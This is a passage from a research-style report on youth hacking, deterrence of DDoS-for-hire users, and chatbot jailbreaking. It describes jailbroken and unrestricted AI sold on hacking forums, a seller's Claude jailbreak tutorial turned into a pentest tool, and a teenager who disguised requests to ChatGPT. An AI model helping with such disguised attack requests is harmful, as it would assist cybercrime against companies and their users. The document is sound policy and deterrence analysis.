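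People who do this may have a good reason even though nobody knows whether it achieves anything. Their behaviour would help show how sincere they are. Someone who wants to expose propaganda should be willing to try the trick on suspicious accounts that share their own opinions, and should stop once a human is clearly replying. Someone who tries it only on political opponents, and continues after a human has answered, is probably using peace as an excuse.

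## How often does rule-breaking for fun lead to serious crime?

Most young people who start with minor hacking seem to stop there. The best available figure still comes from the National Crime Agency's 2022 assessment, in which eight of 67 young booter users (12%) went on to more serious computer crimes. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 22%.

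The 67 booter users were almost certainly not a random sample, because the agency relied heavily on police cases and most young hackers never come to anyone's attention. Heavy users of booters are presumably more likely to get caught, which would make 12% too high for booter users in general. But the figure could also be too low, because contact with the police may have stopped some of the 67 from going further, and others may have committed serious crimes that nobody has traced to them. The assessment also doesn't define "more serious" or give the length of the follow-up.

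The agency had a lower figure for a different group. Of 188 people reported to its cyber unit for preventive work between 2017 and 2020, it knew of nine (under 5%) who had offended again. That count leaves out any offences the agency didn't discover, and it covers only about a year and a half for people reported in late 2020.

None of this shows how serious hackers got started. Even if every serious hacker had begun by using a booter, the vast majority of booter users might still never move on to serious crime.

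### Hackers' criminal careers

Studies that cover more years also find that most hackers stop. Ruiter and Bernaards (2013), in *Verschillen crackers van andere criminelen* ("Do crackers differ from other criminals?"), compared people whom the Dutch police suspected of hacking with other suspects between 1996 and 2009, and found that the two groups had quite similar criminal careers. Middeldorp, Veldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Jong op het verkeerde pad* ("Young and on the wrong path"), report that 76% of the 323 criminal hackers in that study were most active at around the age of 20 and then offended less. About 4% still had a raised risk of offending later in life.

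Middeldorp and colleagues' own research covered youth crime of all kinds. They followed 513,148 Dutch children for 11 years after primary school, and about 13% were suspected of a crime at least once. About one in 13 of those suspects belonged to the group with the heaviest records, typically six or more suspected crimes. This group was 1% of all the children but accounted for 44% of the estimated cost of their generation's crimes. The share of booter users who went further, 12%, therefore doesn't look unusual for young offenders, although a long record isn't the same as a move to more serious crime.

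NSCR's *Offending patterns of hackers in website defacements* describes the largest study of hackers, in which researchers at this Dutch crime institute and an American colleague analysed 2.7 million attacks by 66,553 hackers from 2010 to 2017. The data came from Zone-H, a public archive where hackers report websites they have defaced, or broken into to replace the content. Most hackers made one or a few attacks within a limited period, but a chronic group of 2.9% made 68.5% of all attacks, or roughly 960 each. The researchers identified hackers by the names they used, so a team would look like one very busy person, which makes the attacks seem more concentrated than they were. A person who changed names would look like two people who had both stopped, which has the opposite effect.

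A smaller study of the same archive is less reassuring. The criminologists Christian Howell and David Maimon followed 241 new defacers for a year after their first reported attack, according to Dark Reading's *How Noob Website Hackers Can Become Persistent Threats*. Nearly half either attacked at a high rate throughout (21.5%) or became more active over the year (26%). About 29% made few attacks throughout, and 24% started fast but soon lost interest.

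The most likely explanation for the difference is that a year is too short to see who stops. Someone who defaces websites every week at 17 may well have stopped by 19. Repeating an offence is also different from moving on to a worse one. However, Howell found several of the hackers selling their services and suspected that most of them also did other kinds of hacking.

Serious computer crime may also not be mainly a young person's activity. ITPro's *The rise of teen hackers ‘makes for a good headline’* reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense looked at 418 publicly announced law-enforcement actions and concluded that people in their thirties and forties were the greatest threat. DutchNews.nl's *Half the cyber criminals appearing in court are under 25* (2024), however, reports that defendants in Dutch courts are much younger. The two probably cover different crimes, because police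 forces tend to announce their biggest cases while courts also deal with small ones. If the people behind the biggest cases are middle-aged, some may be former teenage hackers who never stopped, but others may have started as adults.

### Why some people go further

The National Crime Agency attributes the move to serious crime to growing skill, curiosity and social networks. It sees a "realistic possibility" that the main driver is an interest in computing. This makes sense, because breaking into a school network takes much more learning than paying for a booter, and most people who just want to win a game won't bother. But many law-abiding programmers start with the same interest. The agency thinks it leads to crime only in certain circumstances, such as when someone has been a victim or belongs to a group that commits these offences.

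Such groups aren't hard to find, because gaming forums and hacking forums are often sections of the same website. A teenager who came to talk about a game can meet people who discuss harder targets. Howell says existing teams with more skilled members typically recruit new hackers. The agency thinks belonging and "kudos" are probably a key reason people in these networks escalate. It also points out that a language barrier keeps most British teenagers away from the most sophisticated criminals, whose forums are in Russian.

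It is harder to show that friends cause the escalation. *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman, 2022) reports on a survey that asked Dutch students on computing courses three times about their own offending and their friends'. In each round, between 45% and 51% reported an offence such as guessing a password, copying files or hacking. Students who believed that their friends offended were more likely to offend themselves. But in about half the cases they didn't know what their school friends had done, and the researchers found no clear sign that friends' actual offending influenced theirs. The researchers also couldn't explain why students offended more or less from one round to the next.

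This finding is evidence against the idea that bad company explains everything, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers could check only what school friends reported, and online contacts may be the ones who draw a teenager into serious hacking. They also didn't separate minor offences from serious ones, so their results can't show who moves from minor to serious offending.

Money seems to matter more in recent police accounts than in the older Dutch survey, in which hardly any offenders mentioned it. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Dutch police and prosecutors see a new generation of cybercriminals, aged 11 to 25, who want money and status and specialise in stealing data and cryptocurrency. Others often lure children in through games such as Roblox, Fortnite and Minecraft. But in 2022 the British agency thought that exploitation by criminals was unlikely to be a major way for young people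 to get into hacking. Recruitment may have increased since then. However, the Dutch police were describing people they pursue for theft, who would naturally care more about money than young hackers in general.

The National Crime Agency reports that young offenders think they have little to fear from the police because they are young, their offences are minor and the internet hides who they are. It calls this belief mistaken and says it is probably a major reason they continue. The belief isn't entirely wrong, though, since Middeldorp and colleagues describe the chance of getting caught for cybercrime as very small, and a teenager who has got away with it several times has learned this from experience.

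### The trade in jailbroken and unrestricted AI

Criminals can now buy AI that answers requests a mainstream chatbot should refuse. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a subscription service that supposedly answers "without moral or ethical restrictions". The forum price was $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website listed different plans for about $22 to $47 (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). The seller claimed to have built the underlying model, but Sophos couldn't confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the model was a version of Qwen, a freely available model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

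The seller offered Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude, which stop working when the company fixes the weakness they exploit. When Sophos asked for a simple piece of malware, the cheapest plan supplied code, but the researchers didn't run it. The test therefore showed that Luciferus doesn't refuse such requests, but not whether its code works.

Another seller, a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim, did use jailbreaks. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, drew on research by the security company Cato Networks to report that by June 21 Trim had returned with a commercial tool that used jailbroken Claude to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim said the access to Claude had cost $4 from an unofficial reseller, and offered the first 50 testers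 free use.

Trim's move from a free tutorial to a paid product in three months may not have been escalation. There is no sign that Trim began as a hobbyist who jailbroke chatbots for fun, and the tutorial may have been advertising from the start. It is also unclear whether anyone paid for the tool. The case shows that jailbreaking skill can be turned into a business, but not that it usually is.

The best-documented group is one Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, alleging that the group had used stolen keys (codes that give software access to an account) to get into its AI services and had sold that access to others, CyberScoop reported. Customers then made thousands of images that broke the services' rules. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, these included sexual images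 of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft later named four alleged developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

According to Information Security Buzz, the group had creators who built the tools, providers who distributed them and users who made the images. The users didn't need much skill or any interest in how the safeguards worked, so research on curious young hackers is unlikely to explain why they took part. It might explain some of the creators' involvement, but the accounts of the lawsuit don't include their ages or how they started. The members weren't strongly loyal to each other. After the case became public, The Record reported, some suspected members emailed Microsoft to blame the others.

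These were civil allegations, and they depended heavily on the stolen keys, so the Storm-2139 case is a poor guide to what might happen to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account.

### Teenagers arrested in Japan

In three Japanese cases, police said that teenagers had used ChatGPT in computer crimes. Only one case involves a reported attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

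In the earliest case, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over fraudulent contracts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The Japan Times (2025) reported that they were believed to have obtained at least 2,500 contracts in about six months from December 2023 and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. They spent the money on online casinos and game consoles. One boy said he had wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated crime, so money and status both played a part.

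ChatGPT's role seems to have been fairly modest. The boys got into the accounts with login details bought through the messaging app Telegram, and they used ChatGPT in a program that logged in and signed up for contracts automatically. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* describes its purpose as improving efficiency. Neither report mentions a refusal or an attempt to get past one, and a request for help automating a website can look ordinary.

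The case closest to jailbreaking is the attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, in January 2025. That December, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka whom they accused of obtaining about 7.25 million sets of members' data with a program he had made using ChatGPT. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. He also announced the attack in advance and reported on it live on social media, which suggests that he cared about an audience as well. (The Hacker News' *2026* says he did it to buy Pokémon cards, but Jiji Press connects the cards with a separate arrest over someone else's credit card.)

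Police believe he got ChatGPT's help by wording his requests so that they didn't openly mention a cyberattack. If so, he was jailbreaking in the sense used here, because he was trying to get help that the model should have refused. But Jiji Press doesn't report that ChatGPT ever refused him, and a model that failed to detect the code's purpose would have given the same answers.

In the third case, a 15-year-old near Tokyo admitted cancelling 46,812 accounts on the anime streaming service Bandai Channel in one day in November 2025. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that he found the weakness himself, used ChatGPT to write the program and continued after the company tried to block him. He said he had no grudge against the company. The report gives no other motive and doesn't mention safeguards.

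None of these reports describes a boy who began by jailbreaking a chatbot for fun and then turned to crime. The Osaka boy had started programming in elementary school and won an award in a cybersecurity competition. The Bandai suspect had started programming at about nine or ten. ChatGPT seems to have been a tool for people who were already able and willing to hack.

### Does AI replace the group?

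Sophos concludes from services like Luciferus that AI could increase serious hacking by letting unskilled people do more harm. Beginners could already buy ready-made tools such as booters, so the effect depends on how much AI adds. Unlike a booter, which does one thing, a chatbot can write a new program, explain an error and suggest what to try next. Even a modest improvement could matter if it reaches the many people who would otherwise have given up.

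But if beginners can learn from a chatbot, they need the forums and teams that once trained them less. This could prevent some serious crime, because a teenager who never joins a group can't gain status in it or be recruited by its older members.

A Thai case comes closest to this pattern. OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a 26-year-old who taught himself hacking with chatbots. He tried to erase his arrest warrants from police databases and later hacked a gaming website, causing losses of over 200,000 baht. He was already wanted by the police, so having no criminal group to teach him did little to keep him out of crime.

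In Japan, young hackers who use AI still seem to work in groups. The three Rakuten suspects worked together and bought login details from a stranger. In the Kaikatsu case, somebody shared the Osaka boy's program in a group chat, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. Police have since arrested an 18-year-old, who denies part of the allegations, and suspect that others took part, possibly including a boy who was in the sixth grade at the time. One skilled teenager with a chatbot may therefore have supplied a program that a whole group used.

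The increase in harm seems likely to be the larger effect. Besides training, criminal groups supply stolen data, buyers and an audience, none of which a chatbot can easily replace. A teenager who learns alone also gives teachers, parents and the police fewer chances to notice. But this judgement is based on a handful of cases, all of which came to light because the police caught somebody. Nobody seems to have measured whether young hackers with access to chatbots spend less time in criminal groups.

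### Does casual jailbreaking lead to crime?

No study seems to have shown that casual jailbreaking leads to later offending. It would be a mistake to apply the 12% figure for booter users to jailbreakers, because booter users have already attacked somebody. Most of the roughly five million UK adults who had tried to get round a refusal by mid-2024 had probably only reworded a request. If 12% of the five million went on to serious computer crime, that would be 600,000 people, which is hard to believe.

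The things that lead young hackers into serious crime apply unevenly to jailbreakers. Practice at jailbreaking mainly makes someone better at persuading chatbots, which is very different from breaking into a company's network. Contacts are a more plausible route, since someone looking for a prompt could end up on a forum where people like Trim sell criminal tools. If so, the jailbreakers to worry about are the few who join such forums or find a way to make money from what they know.

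Finding out whether jailbreaking leads to serious crime would require following people over several years, for instance by adding questions about jailbreaking to repeated surveys like the one of Dutch computing students. Even a strong link might not mean that one causes the other, because an interest in computers might lead the same person to both. In that survey, students who reported more computer offences also reported more helpful behaviour online. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues suggest that both may appeal to students looking for a challenge, and jailbreaking could easily appeal to them for the same reason.

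## What deters people, and what does not?

Most young hackers stop on their own, but the police would like more of them to stop sooner. Deterrence theory, which goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, assumes that people weigh what they would gain from an offence against the penalty they expect. They judge that penalty by its certainty (how likely they think they are to be caught), its speed (how soon it would follow) and its severity (how much it would hurt).

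Criminologists mostly agree that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Someone who doesn't expect the police to find them has little reason to care whether the sentence is one year or five. The evidence that swift punishment deters people is weaker, although it seems plausible that a teenager would worry more about losing something tomorrow than about a trial in two years.

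All three depend on what people believe, so police won't deter anyone new by catching more offenders if nobody notices. Deterrence can also be partial. Some people keep offending but do so less often, more briefly or more cautiously, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence.

### Five years of booter attacks

The best evidence on deterring young hackers comes from research on booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack data with a timeline of arrests, trials, website seizures and police adverts.

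Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers, which then flood the victim. The researchers used data from decoy servers that attackers had unknowingly included, and which recorded who the victims were. The decoys missed a lot, including about two-thirds of the attacks in the partial logs of one large booter, Webstresser. But the running totals of attacks that booters published on their own websites showed large drops at the same times. (Booters have an obvious reason to exaggerate these totals. The researchers checked them for signs of faking and excluded one booter whose figures were regularly multiples of 1,000.)

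They then modelled the number of attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than independent random events would. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected attacks in a week) = constant + trend + time of year + intervention

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because attacks were growing by about 1% a week and tended to rise in school holidays, so the model accounts for both. The intervention term is zero in ordinary weeks. In the weeks after a police action, it measures how far attacks fell below what the rest of the model predicts. For an FBI action in December 2018, the term was −0.393, which means roughly 32% fewer attacks than expected (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

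Five events came before a statistically significant fall in attacks worldwide:

| Event | All countries | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% for 13 weeks | −48% for 15 weeks | −30% for 7 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% for 3 weeks | −20% for 3 weeks | not significant |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% for 3 weeks | not significant | −24% for 4 weeks |
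| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | −40% for 8 weeks | −27% for 2 weeks | −31% for 7 weeks |
| FBI action, December 2018 | −32% for 10 weeks | −27% for 9 weeks | −49% for 9 weeks |

The longest fall in attacks came after the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The owner did this after a phone call with an FBI agent. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and later ones with the same name never caught on. In December 2018, the FBI announced three arrests and seized 15 domain names (website addresses), which took seven booters offline at once. The closure and the seizures both made it harder to find a working booter, so they may have reduced attacks without frightening anybody.

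Publicised court cases had no consistent effect. In April 2017, for example, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old to two years in custody for running the booter Titaniumstresser, and no significant fall in attacks followed. The largest fall in the table came after the sentencing of a man who had used Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to attack an American university. But its size varied greatly between countries, and Collier and colleagues note that other events may have disrupted the market at the time.

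The method is weak because the researchers looked for unusual drops in the data first and then matched them to events. With so many arrests and trials on the timeline, some would be close to a drop by chance. The eight weeks of reduced attacks after the Mirai sentencing also ended at about the time the FBI acted, so attacks were already well below the expected level. The FBI's action may therefore have partly prolonged an existing decline rather than caused a new one.

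Still, the FBI's action probably had some effect, since seven booters disappeared that day and the totals reported by the surviving booters also fell. Differences between countries also suggest that police action has an effect. After the police took down Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but did not fall significantly in Russia, where people have less reason to fear extradition.

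### Later crackdowns

The police have since tried the same approach on a larger scale. On December 14, 2022, they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. US prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. Even that may overstate the effect, because two of their four attack datasets also show a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there was no comparable takedown. A second round of 13 seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

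Booters come back quickly. Over half of those in the first round returned, typically within a day, and all of those in the second round did, typically within two days. Some had prepared for a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that the FBI seized in December 2018 and that was popular again under a new name three days later. Its operators had registered the new domain six months earlier, and the researchers' old login still worked.

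The booters that returned, though, got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the seized sites had received, and 23 of the first 48 booters never returned. Two of the operators who left tried to sell their domains and code or looked for freelance work. Yet the number of attacks recovered, probably because new booters took over the business or customers found other ways to attack. The threat of arrest seems to have deterred some sellers without ending demand.

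Vu and colleagues also looked at how HackForums users saw the risk. Five years earlier, users had mostly talked about how unskilled the British police were. In the newer discussions, more said they feared arrest, and fewer claimed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. However, HackForums users no longer seem to be a major group of booter customers, so the people whose views changed may have already lost interest.

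Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a server that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Most visitors either saw little danger or didn't know how to hide their address.

The crackdowns continued in April 2026, when police in 21 countries arrested four people, took down 53 domains and sent warnings to more than 75,000 users, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer-security service. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) adds that seized databases had given Europol, the EU's police agency, data on more than three million accounts. The number of users warned is equivalent to about 2.5% of those accounts. Many of the accounts must be abandoned or duplicates, so the real share of users warned is higher, but the chance of arrest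 is still tiny. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of this operation yet.

### Do police adverts work?

Adverts are a much cheaper way to reach people who might use a booter. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts with a warning that booter attacks are illegal, shown to people in the UK who searched for related terms. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds.

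Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States, where Google didn't show the adverts. They scaled both countries' figures to start at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the slope of the trend was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts were running, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on the UK had stopped growing. They stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again.

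The researchers think the adverts kept new customers out of the market by correcting the belief that using a booter is more or less legal. They doubt that the adverts worked by making people afraid. Their explanation fits the agency's own finding that some of the gamers who used booters didn't know they were committing a crime. If it is right, adverts should have little effect on people who already know the law.

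Other police forces copied the idea, with less success. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) evaluated seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022, two in the Netherlands and one each in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in attacks in each country with the change over the same period in similar countries without a campaign. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign.

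With seven tests, there is about a 30% chance of at least one significant result even if no campaign has any effect, and two results in opposite directions look a lot like noise. These results therefore don't establish that the adverts increased attacks in the Netherlands or reduced them in Portugal.

But the study could easily have missed a real effect. Even a 27% fall in Danish attacks was not statistically significant. The adverts also reached only people inside the country, while many attacks come from abroad. In one booter's records, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, a campaign that persuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers to stop would reduce attacks on the country by only about 10%.

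Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest several reasons why their results differ from the British ones. The National Crime Agency was also visiting young people at home at the time, so the visits may have caused part of the British effect. The messages also differed, since the British adverts all warned about the law, while some of the later ones appealed to gamers' consciences with lines such as "DDoS ruins it for everyone". Dutch users clicked on these social messages most, but a click doesn't show that somebody changed their mind. The original finding also may not have been robust, since it failed to replicate with later data from the same source.

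Another possible reason is that more potential customers knew by 2021 that booters were illegal, so the adverts had fewer mistaken beliefs to correct.

The adverts have become more common regardless. In April 2026, American agencies and the Dutch police launched a campaign aimed at people searching for booters in the United States and elsewhere, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska (*U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*). Adverts this cheap might be worth running even if they only work occasionally, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them.

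### Is it fair to target people this way?

*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) calls these campaigns "influence policing" and describes them as potentially controversial. The police took the approach from programmes against radicalisation, and it relies on the systems internet companies built to track people and sell them things.

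The main objection to police warning ads in search results is that they single people out for what they typed into a search engine, which isn't a crime. Someone writing a school essay about booters gets the same warning as someone who wants to buy an attack. The ads also make policing depend on a private company's rules. Google ended the Norwegian campaign early for supposedly breaking its advertising policy.

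Collier and colleagues point out in defence of the adverts that the adverts don't bring anyone into the criminal justice system, which can itself make people more likely to offend. For that reason, a clearly labelled police advert that states the law seems fairly easy to justify, provided the police don't keep a record of who saw it.

Fake booter websites are harder to justify. The National Crime Agency set some up before the seizures of December 2022, aiming to make customers distrust the whole market. People who registered got a warning, and a few got a visit. Vu and colleagues write that such tactics raise questions about entrapment and about whether intervening does harm. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after roughly a week, so the benefit was brief. A teenager who learns that the police ran a fake shop may come to distrust the police as well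 as booters.

### Warnings shown to intruders

The criminologist David Maimon and three colleagues tested warnings on people who had just broken into a computer, and reported two experiments in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). They set up honeypots, which are computers meant to be attacked, and made some of them display a warning once an intruder got in. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins. The second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

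The warning shortened break-ins, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. According to START's *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary by the research consortium that helped to fund the work, the warning made intruders over 20% more likely to end a session sooner. Maimon argued that this matters because an intruder can do much less damage in five minutes than in ten. This is restrictive deterrence, though the summary's title suggests a stronger effect.

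A later experiment looked at what intruders did once inside a computer. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that the warning made intruders with limited privileges less likely to enter commands, but made no difference to those with administrator rights, who have full control of the machine. The warning had no statistically significant effect on intruders as a whole, according to Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, took the results to mean that warnings don't deter intruders, especially those with administrator rights.

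A more basic problem is that many of the intruders may not have been people. Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, ran two year-long studies, found no deterrent effect, and concluded that there were orders of magnitude fewer human attackers than earlier researchers had assumed. A warning can't deter a program that tries thousands of passwords, so if most of the break-ins were automated, these experiments provide little evidence about whether warnings deter people.

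Warnings can deter people in other settings. Moneva and Leukfeldt mention an experiment in which some warning messages halved visits to a website that advertised "barely legal" pornography. Those visitors were human and had probably invested little effort, so they were more like casual jailbreakers than like somebody who has taken over a server.

### Would account bans deter jailbreakers?

For most jailbreakers, the worst realistic penalty is losing an account. X's terms, for example, ban jailbreaking and allow the company to close the accounts of people who do it. A company can also send a warning first. There seem to be no published figures on how often AI companies do either, or on what users do next, so we can only predict the effects from deterrence theory.

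Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of leading to a ban. The chance of at least one ban in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, which seems high.

But if opening a new account takes ten minutes, someone who makes 100 attempts and loses one account on average will spend about ten minutes replacing banned accounts. That is six seconds per attempt, less time than it takes to type the request. Doubling the chance of detection would raise it to 12 seconds.

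Users may also not realise that the risk exists. With these numbers, about 60% of people would make 50 attempts without hearing from the company, and would reasonably conclude that nobody was watching. A warning email after the third attempt might therefore deter more people than a ban after the hundredth, even though the warning carries no penalty.

The numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent. A company may watch an account more closely after flagging it, and skilled users may get better at avoiding detection. But the example shows why it matters so much how hard an account is to replace. If losing it set someone back ten hours, perhaps because it held years of work, the same 1% risk would mean losing six minutes per attempt on average.

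Companies could make accounts harder to open by requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. That would also make chatbots harder to use for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an abusive partner.

Bans would also have to be selective. So many people try to get round refusals that a company that banned them all would lose a large share of its customers, and would often be punishing them for its own mistaken refusals. It makes more sense to ban only people who repeatedly try to get help with something seriously harmful, but then bans won't deter most jailbreakers, because they won't be at risk of one.

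### Where do banned users go?

Displacement is often smaller than one would expect. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. The rest could have switched too, but apparently found it too much trouble. When the police seized booters in 2022, about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, so some customers were looking for an alternative.

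Switching chatbots is much easier than learning to pay with Bitcoin, so displacement should be more common among jailbreakers. How much this matters depends on who moves and where they go. A hobbyist who leaves ChatGPT for a jailbreaking contest has done what the company would want, but someone who wants help with a crime may move to a service without safeguards, such as Luciferus.

A company can't tell from its own logs alone whether people have stopped trying to jailbreak models or have moved elsewhere, because attempts fall either way. It would need to compare data with its competitors or survey the people it has banned.

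Reddit's closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 is the clearest test case so far. In its notice, Reddit said only that the forum had broken Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as usually covering interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that the forum's prompts had caused trouble for Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies, but the notice contains no evidence for this.

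PiunikaWeb reported within hours that displaced users were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner could remove them. The report gave no numbers. It shows that some people moved, but not whether most of them did or whether anyone jailbroke less.

The closest precedent is HackForums, where closing one section reduced attacks for 13 weeks. Reddit's ban is likely to have a smaller effect because a jailbreaker needs only some text, which anyone can copy, while a booter customer needs a service that somebody keeps running. Many jailbreakers also reword their own requests and have never needed a forum.

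However, people who rely on published jailbreaks need a steady supply of new ones, so losing the forum could matter a lot to them. It would probably matter most if developers also fixed weaknesses quickly, because old jailbreaks would then stop working before a new forum had grown.

### When punishment backfires

Punishment can also provoke people. In 1993, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed that people may respond with defiance and offend more if they think a punishment is unfair and feel no attachment to whoever imposes it. Defiance is a response to how an authority treats someone, which distinguishes it from reactance, a response to the loss of a freedom.

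Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks after the police took down Webstresser, while attacks elsewhere fell. Collier and colleagues think these were probably reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The data can't show who launched the attacks, but it is hard to think of another reason for the Dutch exception.

Jailbreakers could easily react similarly. Pliny the Liberator, for one, sees jailbreaking as a contest with the developers. Reddit gave members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak no warning and cited a vague rule, which is nearly the opposite of procedural justice. A company that wants to avoid defiance should probably tell users what they did, which rule they broke and how to appeal.

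A penalty can become a badge of honour, as anti-social behaviour orders (court orders against nuisance behaviour) reportedly did for some British teenagers in the 2000s. A jailbreaker could post a screenshot of a ban as proof that the company takes them seriously. This would only reward people who have an audience, and most jailbreakers probably don't, so it is a poor argument against bans in general, though a better one against publicly naming the people a company has banned.

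### Safe harbours for researchers

The most serious problem with bans is that they may discourage the people most likely to report what they find, while hardly affecting someone who jailbreaks from a throwaway account. In the example above, the penalty depended on how much someone would lose with their account. An anonymous hobbyist loses ten minutes, but a university researcher who tests models under their own name could lose access to the systems they study, and might also worry about a lawsuit or their employer's reaction.

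Research on hackers has long had this problem. Vetterl, for instance, logged in to other people's honeypots to study them, and the dissertation includes a detailed legal analysis to show that this didn't break computer-misuse laws. A student with less time or support might have chosen another topic.

In March 2024, more than a hundred AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that meets certain conditions. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers for good-faith testing. A technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, or at least give researchers a fair way to recover them. Researchers need both, because without an account they can't do much testing even if they are safe from lawsuits. The US Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers provides neither,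 since it only concerns prosecution.

A safe harbour should depend on what people do, because anyone could claim to be a researcher. Booter operators, for example, called their attacks network testing. A company could require people to report serious findings privately, give it a reasonable time to fix the problems, leave other people's data alone and not pass on dangerous output. Someone who wanted the output for its own sake would find these conditions hard to meet.

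Companies would still have an incentive to decide that embarrassing research wasn't done in good faith. An independent reviewer could hear appeals, but would need to see the conversations, which may contain the material the safeguards are meant to block. Letting someone keep attacking a model while somebody checks whether they are sincere is also a risk, though a small one for most jailbreaks. For the few that could help someone cause mass casualties, it would be reasonable to suspend the account first and restore it quickly if the researcher is found to have followed the rules.

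## Can jailbreakers be diverted into legal work?

Diversion programmes are for people who might otherwise break the law, whereas a safe harbour helps people who already want to test models responsibly. British police have run a diversion programme for young hackers since at least 2014, and Dutch police later started two. Nobody seems to run one for jailbreakers, although AI companies now pay some people to jailbreak their models.

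### How Cyber Choices works

Anyone can refer a person to the British programme, Cyber Choices, and the Metropolitan Police often get referrals from parents, teachers, social workers and other officers. Police also find people themselves, for example among the customers of a booter they have taken down. Taking part is voluntary, and the team can't work with someone under investigation for a computer crime until the case is over.

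*An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) describes three measures police use to prevent cybercrime. Officers may visit someone to discuss what they are suspected of, what the law forbids and how they could use their skills legally. They also warn that the person could go to prison or lose their computer and internet access. Officers may also tell the person to stop a particular activity or risk prosecution, in a "cease and desist" letter that they post or hand over during the visit. The police also run full-day workshops with security companies, where invited participants hear talks on the law, training and jobs. Young participants have to bring a parent or guardian.

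The National Crime Agency has also given some people licences for Immersive Labs, an online platform where they can practise security skills safely. The agency thinks many young people don't know they could use their skills in ethical hacking, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. That is plausible, but such a career is realistic only for some of them, because paying for a booter attack or rewording a request to a chatbot takes almost no skill.

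### The Cambridge survey

Bada and her colleagues at Cambridge tried to find out whether the programme works. In February and March 2020, they surveyed people who had received a visit or a letter, or attended a workshop, since March 2018. Because of privacy rules, the National Crime Agency had to forward the 182 invitations. Only 23 people took part, 15 of them aged 12 to 24.

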